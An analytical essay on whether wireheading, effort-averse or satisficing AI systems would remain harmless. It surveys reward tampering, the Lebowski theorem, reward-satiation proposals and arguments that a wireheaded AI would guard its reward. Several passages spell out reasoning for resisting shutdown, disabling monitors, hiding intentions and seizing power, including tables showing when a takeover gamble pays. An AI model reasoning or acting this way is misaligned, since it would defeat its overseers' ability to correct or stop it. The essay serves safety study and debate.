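# Would AI systems that wirehead, avoid effort or satisfice stay harmless?

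## Three motivational defects and what it would mean for them to limit themselves

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by reward. The system, called an agent, takes an action and receives a numerical score, and training pushes it towards actions that bring higher scores. The designers choose the score to stand for something they care about, such as a clean floor or a good summary. For a clean floor, a sensor measures the floor and a program turns the measurement into a score, though in some set-ups a person enters the score by hand. An agent that can tamper with the sensor or the program, or influence the person, can raise its score while leaving the floor dirty.

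*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a small example of wireheading. The agent moves around a grid collecting rewards. One tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the software can handle, about 10^16. Rewards elsewhere on the grid are far smaller, so an agent that chooses its actions by expected reward goes to the tile.

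Once its reward is at the maximum, the agent might sit on the tile for good, in which case a very intelligent agent with this flaw would be no more dangerous than a stupid one. Or it might have reason to stop anyone who could move it off the tile. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, says that an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum might stop doing anything or, if it is powerful, might act to keep people from interrupting it.

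The same question applies to an AI that dislikes effort and to one that stops at "good enough". Both traits are defects in a worker. Such a defect would be self-limiting if it were also enough, on its own, to keep the system from doing large-scale harm.

### Wireheading, laziness and satisficing

Wireheading means gaining reward by interfering with how it is measured or delivered, instead of doing what the designers meant it to encourage. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the word to Larry Niven's novels, in which addicts run wires into the pleasure centres of their brains. Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026) traces it to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

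Africa and Ting also give a very simple example. A language model writes a summary and then grades it, and the grade is its reward. The model can get the maximum reward by writing nonsense and giving it full marks.

Wireheading differs from the more familiar kind of cheating, in which the measurement works as built but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. In one boat-racing game, the points counter worked correctly, but an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly and lost every race. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly chosen reward, and they think the two need different repairs. A better-designed score would fix the boat-racing agent, but the self-grading model needs someone else to control its grade.

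An agent's reward channel is everything between the world and the reward number it receives, including the sensors, the code, and the people who give ratings or send updates. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own, and replaces its reward program with one that always returns the maximum. The term "wireheading" has no settled definition. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it only for tampering with the signal as it enters the learning algorithm, and has separate names for tampering with the sensors and with the reward program. The broad definition covers all three.

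*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines when an idealised learner would choose to do this, given a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A "delusion box" sits between the learner and the world. It runs any program the learner gives it and can replace whatever the learner observes, including the reward, so the learner can program it to output a reward of 1 every time. Suppose the learner assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r from behaving normally. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that normal behaviour would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If normal behaviour earns 0.5, the learner switches by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists; if it earns 0.9, the learner may hold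 off until it is about 91% sure. A higher reward from normal behaviour can delay the switch, but enough evidence that the box exists will eventually cause it.

Laziness is a preference against effort. In a formal agent, it is a penalty for effort that is subtracted from the value of what the agent would achieve, and the agent chooses the option with the highest result. Suppose a thorough job is worth 10 points and takes 8 units of effort, while a quick one is worth 6 and takes 1. If the penalty is one point per unit, the thorough job scores 2 and the quick one 5, so the lazy agent does the quick one. Whoever defines the penalty decides what counts as a unit of effort, such as computing time, energy or number of actions. This kind of lazy agent is still a maximiser, because it looks for the best option available and treats effort as one of the things that make an option worse.

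That separates it from the satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set threshold and doesn't look for the best one. People often don't distinguish the two in ordinary speech. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the difference using two people. One is lazy in the strict sense and hates doing the slightest bit more work than necessary. The other does whatever gets the job done and then stops, without trying especially hard to keep the work down.

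The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisficing" from "satisfy" and "suffice". His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers at or above that price count as 1, and lower offers count as 0. Simon points out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This is his first reply to the objection that a rational seller would hold out for $25,000 rather than accept $16,000.

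Safety had nothing to do with it. Simon wanted a theory of choice for creatures with limited time and brainpower, and chess showed how much effort a threshold could save. A sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game allows roughly 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for a clearly winning position, and stopping on finding one, Simon could get by with examining fewer than 100. (An agent whose utility merely stops rising at some cap is a bounded-utility maximiser, which still searches for the best option.)

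### Reward and utility

Whether an agent has reason to wirehead depends on what it chooses its actions to achieve. Suppose a robot receives one point for every blue pixel in its camera image and chooses the actions it expects to produce the most future reward signal. The forum post *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* points out that such a reward favours showing itself solid blue over travelling about in search of blue things, which its designers may have had in mind. Holding a blue screen in front of the lens would work, as would rewriting the pixel counter if the robot can reach it.

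A utility-maximising robot that wants blue things to exist picks actions by how good it expects the resulting world to be, judged by its present goals. Putting a blue screen in front of its lens would add at most one blue object, and would block its view. If the robot considered rewriting its goal so that every possible world scored a billion, it would judge that plan by its present goal and reject it because it would create no more blue things.

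In symbols, the reward-maximiser picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], and the utility-maximiser the action with the highest E[U(world)]. The program that turns the world into r₁ and r₂ is itself a piece of the world, and actions can change it. U is whatever the agent's standard happens to be at the moment of choosing. ("Wants" is shorthand for this kind of ranking. Nobody needs to settle whether the robot feels anything.)

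Having a utility function does not guarantee the second pattern, though, because a goal about observations, such as what a camera shows, behaves like a reward. Ring and Orseau also analysed a goal-seeking agent whose utility function is defined over its observations, and it uses the delusion box as well.

Training by reward also doesn't guarantee a reward-maximising agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a search through possible policies, or rules for choosing actions, for one that collects a lot of reward. Many different policies can do this. The paper recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, as it had learned to do in training. Whether any trained system aims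 at reward at all is therefore a separate question.

### Discounting and instrumental reasons

An agent that adds up future rewards usually weights them by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The total becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and with γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

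For an agent that receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever, the total comes to 1/(1 − γ). That is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The spread over time changes even more than the total. At 0.9, the first ten steps hold about 65% of the value. At 0.99 they hold less than 10%, and nearly everything the agent stands to gain lies further off. (Not every model works like this. Ring and Orseau's reward-driven agent counts every step equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores the rest.)

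Africa and Ting use this sum to prove that wireheading beats honest work under three assumptions: tampering yields the full reward of 1, honest work yields at most some lower amount, and tampering is available in every state. If honest work yields at most 0.7, the agent gives up at least 0.3 on each step it spends working honestly. This holds for every discount factor below 1, so short-sighted and far-sighted agents both tamper. The proof relies heavily on the third assumption, which means that nothing anyone does can take away the opportunity to tamper.

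If a system can lose its opportunities to pursue a goal, it has an instrumental reason to protect them. An instrumental reason is a reason to want something because it helps with another goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once somebody turns it off, so it should try to keep people from doing that, even if it has no fear of death. More computing power would also help it play, so it has an instrumental reason to get more. Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

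In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes instrumental goals from final goals, which an agent has for their own sake. He argues that an agent has a reason to survive if its final goal extends some way into the future, because it can then help achieve that goal. Bostrom also warns against thinking of this reason as an urge. People file tax returns to save themselves trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

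Under Everitt and colleagues' test, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Both conditions are required, so an agent that cannot affect its off switch has no instrumental goal concerning the switch, however much reward depends on it.

### Three claims about a defective system

Go back to the agent on the grid and suppose it finds the tile on its first day. It stays there, learns nothing more, bothers nobody, and after a week its owners delete it. Three different claims are true of this agent, which is probably why people run them together:

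- It does no harm.
- It never becomes capable enough to do harm.
- It is useless, so its developers replace it.

The claim that a wireheading, lazy or satisficing system would do no harm is about its motivation. On this view, however capable the system is, its goals give it no sufficient reason to do anything drastic. To assess the claim, we have to imagine that such a system could seize resources or disable its overseers, and ask whether it would.

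The claim about capability depends on when the defect takes effect. An agent that reaches the tile before it has learned to do much may stay incompetent, but one that first learns to plan, write software and persuade people will have both the defect and the capability. For a lazy or satisficing system, the question is whether it stops learning or improving itself before it gets that far. The claim about capability could hold for a system even if the claim about motivation doesn't, because the system would do harm if it had the means but never acquires them.

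Those are the two things "self-limiting" can mean. In both, something about the system itself holds it back.

The claim about uselessness is a prediction about developers. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly says that companies are unlikely to build lazy AIs, because the industry is competitive and users don't want an assistant that is lazy about their requests. That could be right whether or not a lazy AI would be safe. If developers scrap a defective system, they are the ones who limit it, and its replacement may not have the defect.

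## The case that these defects keep an AI system harmless

The best-known statement of this view is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero does as little as he can. Despite the name, Bach offered no proof. *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’* (Handelman, 2018) repeated the remark on a computer security blog in April 2018.

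Bach's target was the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imagined AI that wants paperclips and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories for making them. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, explains the joke that such an AI would foresee how long and difficult the job was and alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. The post also quotes a much older version from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a dim machine does what people tell it, while a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it. Even this comic version isn't entirely reassuring, because some of the machines deceive their owners by pretending to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

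### The argument with its premises written out

*The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay in a series that tries to present arguments against AI catastrophe charitably, considers machines that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001. They would learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and take it as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because its training examples might not have taught it that these don't count. A defender of the Lebowski theorem would reply that the machine could much more easily feed its cameras pictures of smiling faces, add to the smile counter directly, or edit its own code so that the score is always the largest possible number. Any of these would be faster than rebuilding the solar system and less likely to go wrong.

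As an explicit argument, it goes like this:

1. The system chooses its actions by how much reward it expects to receive.
2. Once it is capable of seizing power on a large scale, it can also tamper with its reward, and tampering is quicker and more likely to succeed.
3. Tampering takes its reward to the maximum, and a system with maximum reward wants nothing more.
4. So a system that could seize power will tamper with its reward instead, and then stop.

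The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A commenter under the essay asked whether "bother" and "harder" assume that the AI is lazy. The argument doesn't need that assumption. A reward-maximising agent with no penalty for effort has no reason to avoid a plan just because it is hard, but difficulty usually makes a plan slower and riskier, which lowers its expected discounted reward. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.99, and it can either tamper in one step with a 99% chance of success or spend 100 steps on a takeover with a 50% chance. Success in either case brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and failure brings nothing. Tampering is then worth about 98 and the takeover about 18. With a discount factor of 0.9999 the delay hardly matters, but the takeover is still worth only about half as much as tampering, because it is about half as likely to work.

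The argument also requires only that tampering be easier than taking over the world, a condition that is easy to meet. Sometimes tampering is very easy. Africa and Ting let two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, determine their own reward by grading their own work. The models inflated their grades substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, particularly when summarising.

The claim that a system with maximum reward has nothing left to pursue is weaker. Critics reply that it would still have reason to protect its reward, and so might fight anyone who tried to switch it off. Some tampering also leaves the reward below its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post that accompanies the paper by Everitt and colleagues, describes an agent on a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent can push a word on the grid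 so that rocks earn the reward. Because there are more rocks than diamonds, the agent's best strategy is to push the word and then collect rocks, so it keeps working after it has tampered. The Lebowski argument works only if tampering raises the reward to its maximum and keeps it there, as in the example of the edited code.

The argument also assumes that the system seeks reward. Training by reward can produce a system that aims at something else, like the video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The commenter who asked about laziness also thought Bach's claim was false, because many people pursue goals that are much harder than getting large amounts of drugs.

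### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the Lebowski theorem usually dispute this same assumption. The essay quotes a 2008 paper in which Omohundro describes a chess machine that wants to win as many games as possible and keeps a tally in its memory. It could raise the tally without playing. But if its goal is really to win chess games, it won't, because editing the tally wins no games. The robot that wants blue things to exist rejects a rewritten goal for the same kind of reason. Omohundro expects the machine to also guard the tally against such edits.

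A defender of the theorem can answer that the designers gave the machine a tally and a definition of winning, and told it to increase the tally. On this view, the machine may be able to recognize that editing the tally is cheating, but it has no reason to avoid it.

The defender can also accuse the critics of inconsistency. People who worry about AI say it's extremely hard to make a machine follow the intended meaning of our safety instructions. Yet they assume the chess machine understands "winning at chess" so well that it never cheats, however clever the method. If designers can achieve that for chess, they could also tell the machine to win as many games as possible, avoid anything that might cause a catastrophe and ask when unsure, and it would follow the intended meaning of those instructions too. If they can't, the machine is at least as likely to cheat at chess as to wreck the world,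 and cheating at chess is harmless.

The essay's reply on behalf of the critics is that designers may well find a way to build safety instructions in robustly, but they will have many chances to get it wrong, and any one failure could be catastrophic. If twenty independent projects each had a 90% chance of producing a harmless wireheader and a 10% chance of producing a machine that pursues some badly specified goal out in the world, the chance of at least one dangerous machine would be about 88%, and the harmless wireheaders would do nothing to offset the danger.

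This is correct, but it doesn't explain why a machine would respect the meaning of one instruction and not another. A better reply is that the chess machine resists wireheading because its goal concerns the world and not the tally, which doesn't require it to respect the true meaning of any instruction. A goal about the world can still be the wrong goal. One commenter expects the machine to pick up a goal that merely correlates with its reward, and to end up filling the universe with boards piled high with microscopic chess pieces. Such a machine would have no reason to edit its tally, since that produces no chess pieces, and no reason to follow what its designers meant by "winning". It would judge any plan by the goal it has, so the critics don't contradict themselves when they expect it both to refuse to wirehead and to ignore its safety instructions.

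However, the critics' example, Omohundro's chess machine, is a utility-maximising agent, so it is not evidence about a system that chooses its actions by expected reward. For that kind of system, the Lebowski argument's starting point is true by definition.

### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

Bach's slogan is about a system that is already superintelligent. Another version of the argument concerns whether a system that wants reward would ever become superintelligent.

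*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) contains an early hint of this argument. The paper is about what could happen if an AI improved itself beyond human control while pursuing the wrong goals. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the time, writing that such an agent might wirehead and might not be able to become superintelligent. The reason they give for the second possibility is that the agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware, not that it might wirehead. A reward-maximising agent with a good model of itself would not have this handicap.

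A 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued that reward tampering could itself keep an AI system from becoming superintelligent. A system has to pass through lower levels of skill during training, and if it learns to tamper with its reward at one of them, it has no use for more intelligence. Its training would probably stall as well, because once every action earns the maximum, the reward no longer shows which actions were better. Hackable rewards would then shut down ambitious systems before they became dangerous. Other people have reached the same idea independently. In *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum user describes safeguards that get weaker as the AI gets smarter, until it breaks them and "bricks" itself, or makes itself useless. The user thought the idea was so obvious that researchers must already have considered and rejected it.

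The awkward consequence concerns safety research. Put skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and say that a system becomes dangerous at 60:

- If the system can tamper with its reward at a skill of 20, it stalls at 20.
- If researchers secure the reward channel so that tampering takes a skill of 50, the system stalls at 50. It is more useful and still harmless.
- If they secure the channel further, so that tampering takes a skill of 80, the system passes 60 on the way and the valve has gone.

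The 2019 post adds a point from computer security, where it is easy to build a system that you can't break into yourself but very hard to build one that nobody else can. An AI only slightly more intelligent than its designers might therefore get through their best protections, unless they had aligned it so well that it didn't want to. So moderate progress in safety could be much more dangerous than very little. The post describes this last step as the most speculative part of the argument, and expresses fair confidence only that an unsafe AI would tamper with its reward before it found more distant ways to raise it.

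Recent language models give some reason to doubt that early tampering ends learning. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found reward hacks by trying things at random, while newer models often reason about how they will be scored and deliberately take steps they know are misaligned. Evidently reward hacking hasn't kept models from becoming more skilful, including at reward hacking itself. However, reward hacking in this broad sense includes exploiting a badly written test, which raises the score on one task without changing the reward for any other. A model that gained lasting control of its whole reward might still stop learning.

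### Why developers would close the valve

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in reply to the 2019 post that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward would probably want to protect that reward, which would make the AI dangerous. If it didn't want to, its builder would probably shut it down and try a different design. The new design would probably be unsafe too, because a builder who ended up with a wireheader must have been far from a safe design.

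The post's author answered that the claim was about training. It wasn't clear that anyone could train a system without safety in mind to the point where it was more likely to gain intelligence than to find an easy way to hack its reward. Dai thought this more sensible than Bach's slogan, but didn't see how the valve could stay open. Dai argued that people want AIs to do things other than hack their rewards, so when an AI starts hacking its reward, or looks likely to, they will secure whatever channel it is using. If safety researchers refuse to help, the people working on capabilities will do it themselves, and Dai didn't expect the extra work to slow them down much.

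The author didn't dispute any of this, but replied that the post was mainly meant to point out a consideration they hadn't seen anyone mention, and that it might matter for deciding which safety work to fund. The author suggested, with low confidence, that work on nearer-term problems such as safer self-driving cars could do more harm than good if done badly, because it might make a sudden leap to superintelligence more likely.

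Dai's objection seems right, and it takes away most of the argument's practical force. On the scale above, a developer whose system stalls at 20 has nothing to sell. The developer raises the difficulty of tampering to 50 and then to 80 to get a working product, and may not know that the danger begins at 60. Safety researchers who held back would delay this only slightly. Another participant guessed that if the first superintelligent AI destroyed itself, somebody would try again within weeks, unless the destruction was spectacular enough to frighten everyone into stopping. A third agreed that the builder would try again, and described the builder making wireheading harder each time until an AI kills the builder in order to wirehead.

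The same thing can happen within a single system if developers retrain it instead of replacing it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* illustrates this with a takeover scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An AI that wants reward and approval sometimes cheats to get them, for instance by disabling a monitoring system to hide flaws in its work. Developers can train only against the cheating they catch, so the AI becomes more careful and patient but no better aligned. They want its labour, so they carry on. Eventually they see no cheating at all, and the AI takes control once it is confident of succeeding. In this scenario, retraining removes the protection the defect gave and also teaches the AI to wait.

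### Giving the system its reward

If hackable rewards fail as a safeguard because developers have no use for a wireheading system, one remedy is for developers to want the defect, or at least tolerate it. In *Wireheading as containment*, ckl proposes deliberately using wireheading to contain an AI, but concedes that a hardware problem may make this unworkable.

The satiation proposal is more practical. Some unintended preferences are easy to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score, its developers can give it one so that it has no need to cheat. In the proposal's main example, they give the AI a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. The comparison is with hunger, which would drive most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but causes little trouble among people who have enough food. This may be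 the strongest form of the harmless-defect view, because a satisfied system can keep doing useful work. If it does, nobody needs to replace it, and Dai's commercial objection no longer applies.

The proposal includes a rough condition for when such a system would leave its developers in charge. One example is a system that wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1% risk of ending up with 0. It should refuse to attempt a takeover as long as its chance of success is below about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing the reward. At 90% confidence, it would need at least an 89% chance of success to attempt one, but at 50% confidence it would need a little under 50%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much the system trusts its developers, who could be lying to it or testing it.

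The condition also limits the protection. A system vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain of winning, and the proposal acknowledges that such a system might well take control. The proposal aims to keep AI systems cooperative through a critical period, which is much less than Bach's slogan promised. It also covers only the preferences that developers know about. If the AI also has a hidden ambition, that ambition could still drive its behavior after its wish for reward is satisfied. Asking the AI what it wants doesn't settle whether it has such an ambition. When the proposal's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

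Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately giving a model a preference that can be satisfied. The AI safety organisation hopes that flawed training will then strengthen a wish to score well on the current task instead of something worse, such as a wish for lasting power, much as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam. Developers would tell the deployed model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that can't finish a program would then have no reason to fake a pass, and could admit that it failed. The plan would not stop a model that cheats out of habit, without thinking about its score. Redwood Research also warns that presenting score-seeking as acceptable could lead to more cheating during training, and it was still running experiments on the idea when it published the proposal.

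Both proposals have a commercial weakness because they may make a model less useful. A model may keep working after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time because it wants the reward. If the reward is guaranteed, the model may stop early or think less carefully. Some people who commented on drafts of the satiation proposal couldn't see why the model would become any less useful, while others were nearly certain that the loss of usefulness would make the proposal fail. If the loss is large, developers will be tempted to withhold part of the reward to get more work out of the model, which would give it a reason to cheat again.

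## The case that a system with maximum reward would still protect it

A system that has set its reward to the maximum can't raise it any further, but it can still lose it. Somebody might switch the system off, or notice the tampering and repair the reward channel. Critics of the Lebowski theorem think this possibility is enough to make a wireheading system dangerous. Their argument is short:

1. The system can receive only so much reward at any one step.
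2. It wants the largest total, and the total also depends on how many steps the reward lasts.
3. People can end the reward by switching the system off or repairing the channel.
4. So the system can expect more reward if it stops people from doing either.

Wei Dai's objection in the 2019 exchange about hackable rewards relied on this reasoning. A system that can work out that hacking its reward function would increase its reward can also work out that it would get more reward if nobody could shut it down or change the function back. It only has to add up the future rewards under different plans and find that some plans end them early.

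### What a longer-lasting reward is worth

Suppose the system receives a reward of 1 at every step, and after each step it has a chance h of losing the reward permanently. The probability that it still has the reward n steps from now is (1 − h)ⁿ, and discounting multiplies the value of that step's reward by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. The expected total is therefore 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

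With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of loss per step, the expected total reward is about 50. If the system can cut the risk to 0.1%, the total rises to about 91, although no single reward has gone up. With γ at 0.5, the same cut raises the total only from 1.98 to 2.00.

The last column of the table below shows the chance of success above which a drastic action is worth trying for the system. The action cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1% if it works and ends all reward if it fails.

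| Discount factor | Total at 1% risk per step | Total at 0.1% risk per step | Gamble pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 18% |

The size of the maximum reward doesn't affect this result. If the system received a million per step instead of 1, every total would be a million times larger, but the last column would stay the same. Capping the reward per step therefore doesn't remove the incentive to protect that reward, though strong discounting nearly does.

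A wireheaded system can also protect its reward without giving any up. Its reward is stuck at 1 whatever it does, so it can spend all its time on security, whereas a system that earns reward by doing its task would lose a day's reward if it spent a day fortifying its power supply. Even if the wireheaded system had to go without reward while it worked on security, at a discount factor of 0.99 it would accept up to 29 steps without reward to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.1%, with the 1% risk remaining until the work was done.

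However, strong discounting helps only when the danger is slow. If people are about to shut the system down, the risk might be 90% per step. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 would then expect a total discounted reward of only 1.05, and cutting the risk to 0.1% would nearly double it. Such a system would ignore a law that might shut it down next year, but it would respond to an engineer who was about to unplug it.

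A participant in the 2019 exchange illustrated the effect of short-sightedness with a system whose goal is to have as much current as possible flow through one particular wire. If the distant future counts toward that goal, the system's best plan is to gather energy from across the universe and feed it through the wire gradually. But a system that is short-sighted enough might send a high voltage through itself immediately and burn out.

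### How a reward agent turns into a survival agent

Ring and Orseau had already reached a similar conclusion in 2011, using idealised agents. They first considered agents that cannot die and so risk nothing by using the delusion box. The reward-driven and goal-seeking agents use it, and so does an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly, which programs the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that wants knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

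Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by putting each agent's code inside the environment, where events can change it. For the reward-driven agent, they analysed a simple case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. Before that happens, the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1. It then receives 1 at every step until its code changes, and 0 afterwards.

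Suppose another agent's only goal is to keep its original code, and it scores 1 for every step on which it does. Its best plan is the same as the reward agent's, because the two get the same score in every situation. The reward agent has in effect acquired a goal of surviving, though nobody gave it one, because the box has left survival as the only difference between good and bad outcomes.

This equivalence holds for an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way, but they offer this as a reasonable assumption. They describe most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems.

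The result is also weaker evidence of aggression than it may seem, because a survival agent's behavior depends on what threatens it. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways of reaching a safe state. They also show that a survival agent can become very timid. In one of their environments, a particular action deletes the agent's program for one step. An agent that thinks it may be in such an environment will eventually stop trying that action for good, even if the danger has passed.

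Their goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, so its lifetime total can never exceed 1. Until then, it still has some reason to stay safe. It may look for a secure place and then use the box for as long as it needs to, or it may pursue the goal in the outside world and leave the box alone. Once it has collected its 1, it has no more reward to protect, whereas an agent whose reward is capped only at each step still has future reward to protect.

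In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise the discounted total of its future reward signal, according to the philosopher John Danaher's summary for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. The AI seizes its own reward circuit and holds the signal at full strength. It then takes control of all available resources to keep the signal up, with the enormous effort and ingenuity of an addict securing the next fix. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Daniel Dewey similarly argued that an AI that rewards itself may go on acquiring energy, space and freedom from interference.

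The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks stories of this kind confuse intelligence with ambition. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his objection that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, and that people who expect AI to depose its masters are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto it. Pinker is right that intelligence brings no desires with it, but the argument starts from a system that already wants reward, and everything else follows from planning how to keep it. Grace's guide also gives a better objection, consistent with the table above, that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

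### Why an advanced learner might want the signal

The argument so far assumes that the system wants reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced learner would come to pursue reward even if its designers meant it only as information about something else. When people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked sending the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

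Cohen and Hutter explained the idea with a thought experiment in an article for The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number, and the agent's reward is the number in the camera image. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the image, so the agent can't tell from experience which of the two its future rewards will follow.

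A rational agent would want to find out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, if it could do so easily. It could write a different number on a piece of paper and hold it between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper. The agent would remember a reward that differed from the number on the box, and from then on it would try to make the camera see a 1.

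The full argument rests on six assumptions about the agent:

- It is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer, which in the example is the one about the box.
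- Testing the hypotheses against each other costs little, whichever is true.
- With a rich enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that nobody can rule out on theoretical grounds.
- It can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and easy tests explain why the agent would interfere with its reward, and those about what it can achieve and whom it can beat explain why people couldn't stop it. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter add that this interference would lead to disaster because the agent never stops trying to make it more likely that the camera will see a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so people would be competing with it for every joule on Earth. It is a separate question whether guarding a camera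 could really take that much energy.

One reader understood the argument up to the point where the agent interferes with its reward, but did not see how the six assumptions alone led to catastrophe. This complaint is fair, because the assumptions describe an agent that can win a conflict with people but don't explain why it would start one. The extra step about lasting reward is needed to explain that.

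The assumption about bias is also open to doubt. Cohen accepts that it would probably fail for an agent that has only seen chessboards, because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess and the memory cell that records the result. But Cohen expects the assumption to hold for agents that do economically useful work, because they have to model the real world anyway.

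Other critics doubt that a capable agent would pursue reward at all. A monk may expect a narcotic to feel better than any meditation, but refuse it because he also expects it to change what he wants. An AI could likewise understand exactly how to tamper with its reward and not want to.

In reply, Cohen described an agent that is constantly dropped into unfamiliar video games and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to form theories about what brings reward in each game and act on them. Cohen argues that, having found this strategy so useful, the agent would at least consider it elsewhere and would find that it works there too. The argument holds whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or has some deeper motive, so long as it pursues reward.

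The example shows that a very good general learner must be able to pursue reward deliberately in some situations, but not that it would do so in every situation, at the expense of whatever else it wants. Many people, for example, try hard to score points in a game but would see no reason to hack the scoreboard.

Even if critics are right to doubt that trained systems pursue reward, an AI might still guard its reward button. Quintin Pope, one of those critics, expects an AI to want control of the button so that nobody can use it to change the AI's values. The AI would be guarding its values instead of its reward, but its behavior might look the same to people trying to reach the button.

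### Protecting a reward it doesn't have yet

The systems described so far already control their reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors argue that the prospect of tampering with its reward later gives a system reason to protect itself and deceive people now.

They compare the system to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The cub does tricks to get the fish. As an adult, it realises that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, and it stops doing tricks. In the same way, an AI may behave well throughout training, when people watch it closely and it has no chance to tamper. Later it learns how reinforcement learning works and realises that every past success ended with a high number in a certain memory location. If it could write to that location, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step,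 whether or not it had done anything useful.

The system would also realise that its operators might notice the tampering and shut it down. It would have to prevent this and keep its computer supplied with electricity and replacement parts, which might require controlling a large part of the economy. Until it had a workable plan, tampering would only expose it, so its best course would be to hide its intentions, gather power and wait. The paper adds that the reward available after a takeover could be so much greater that the system might care about earlier reward only as a way of avoiding suspicion.

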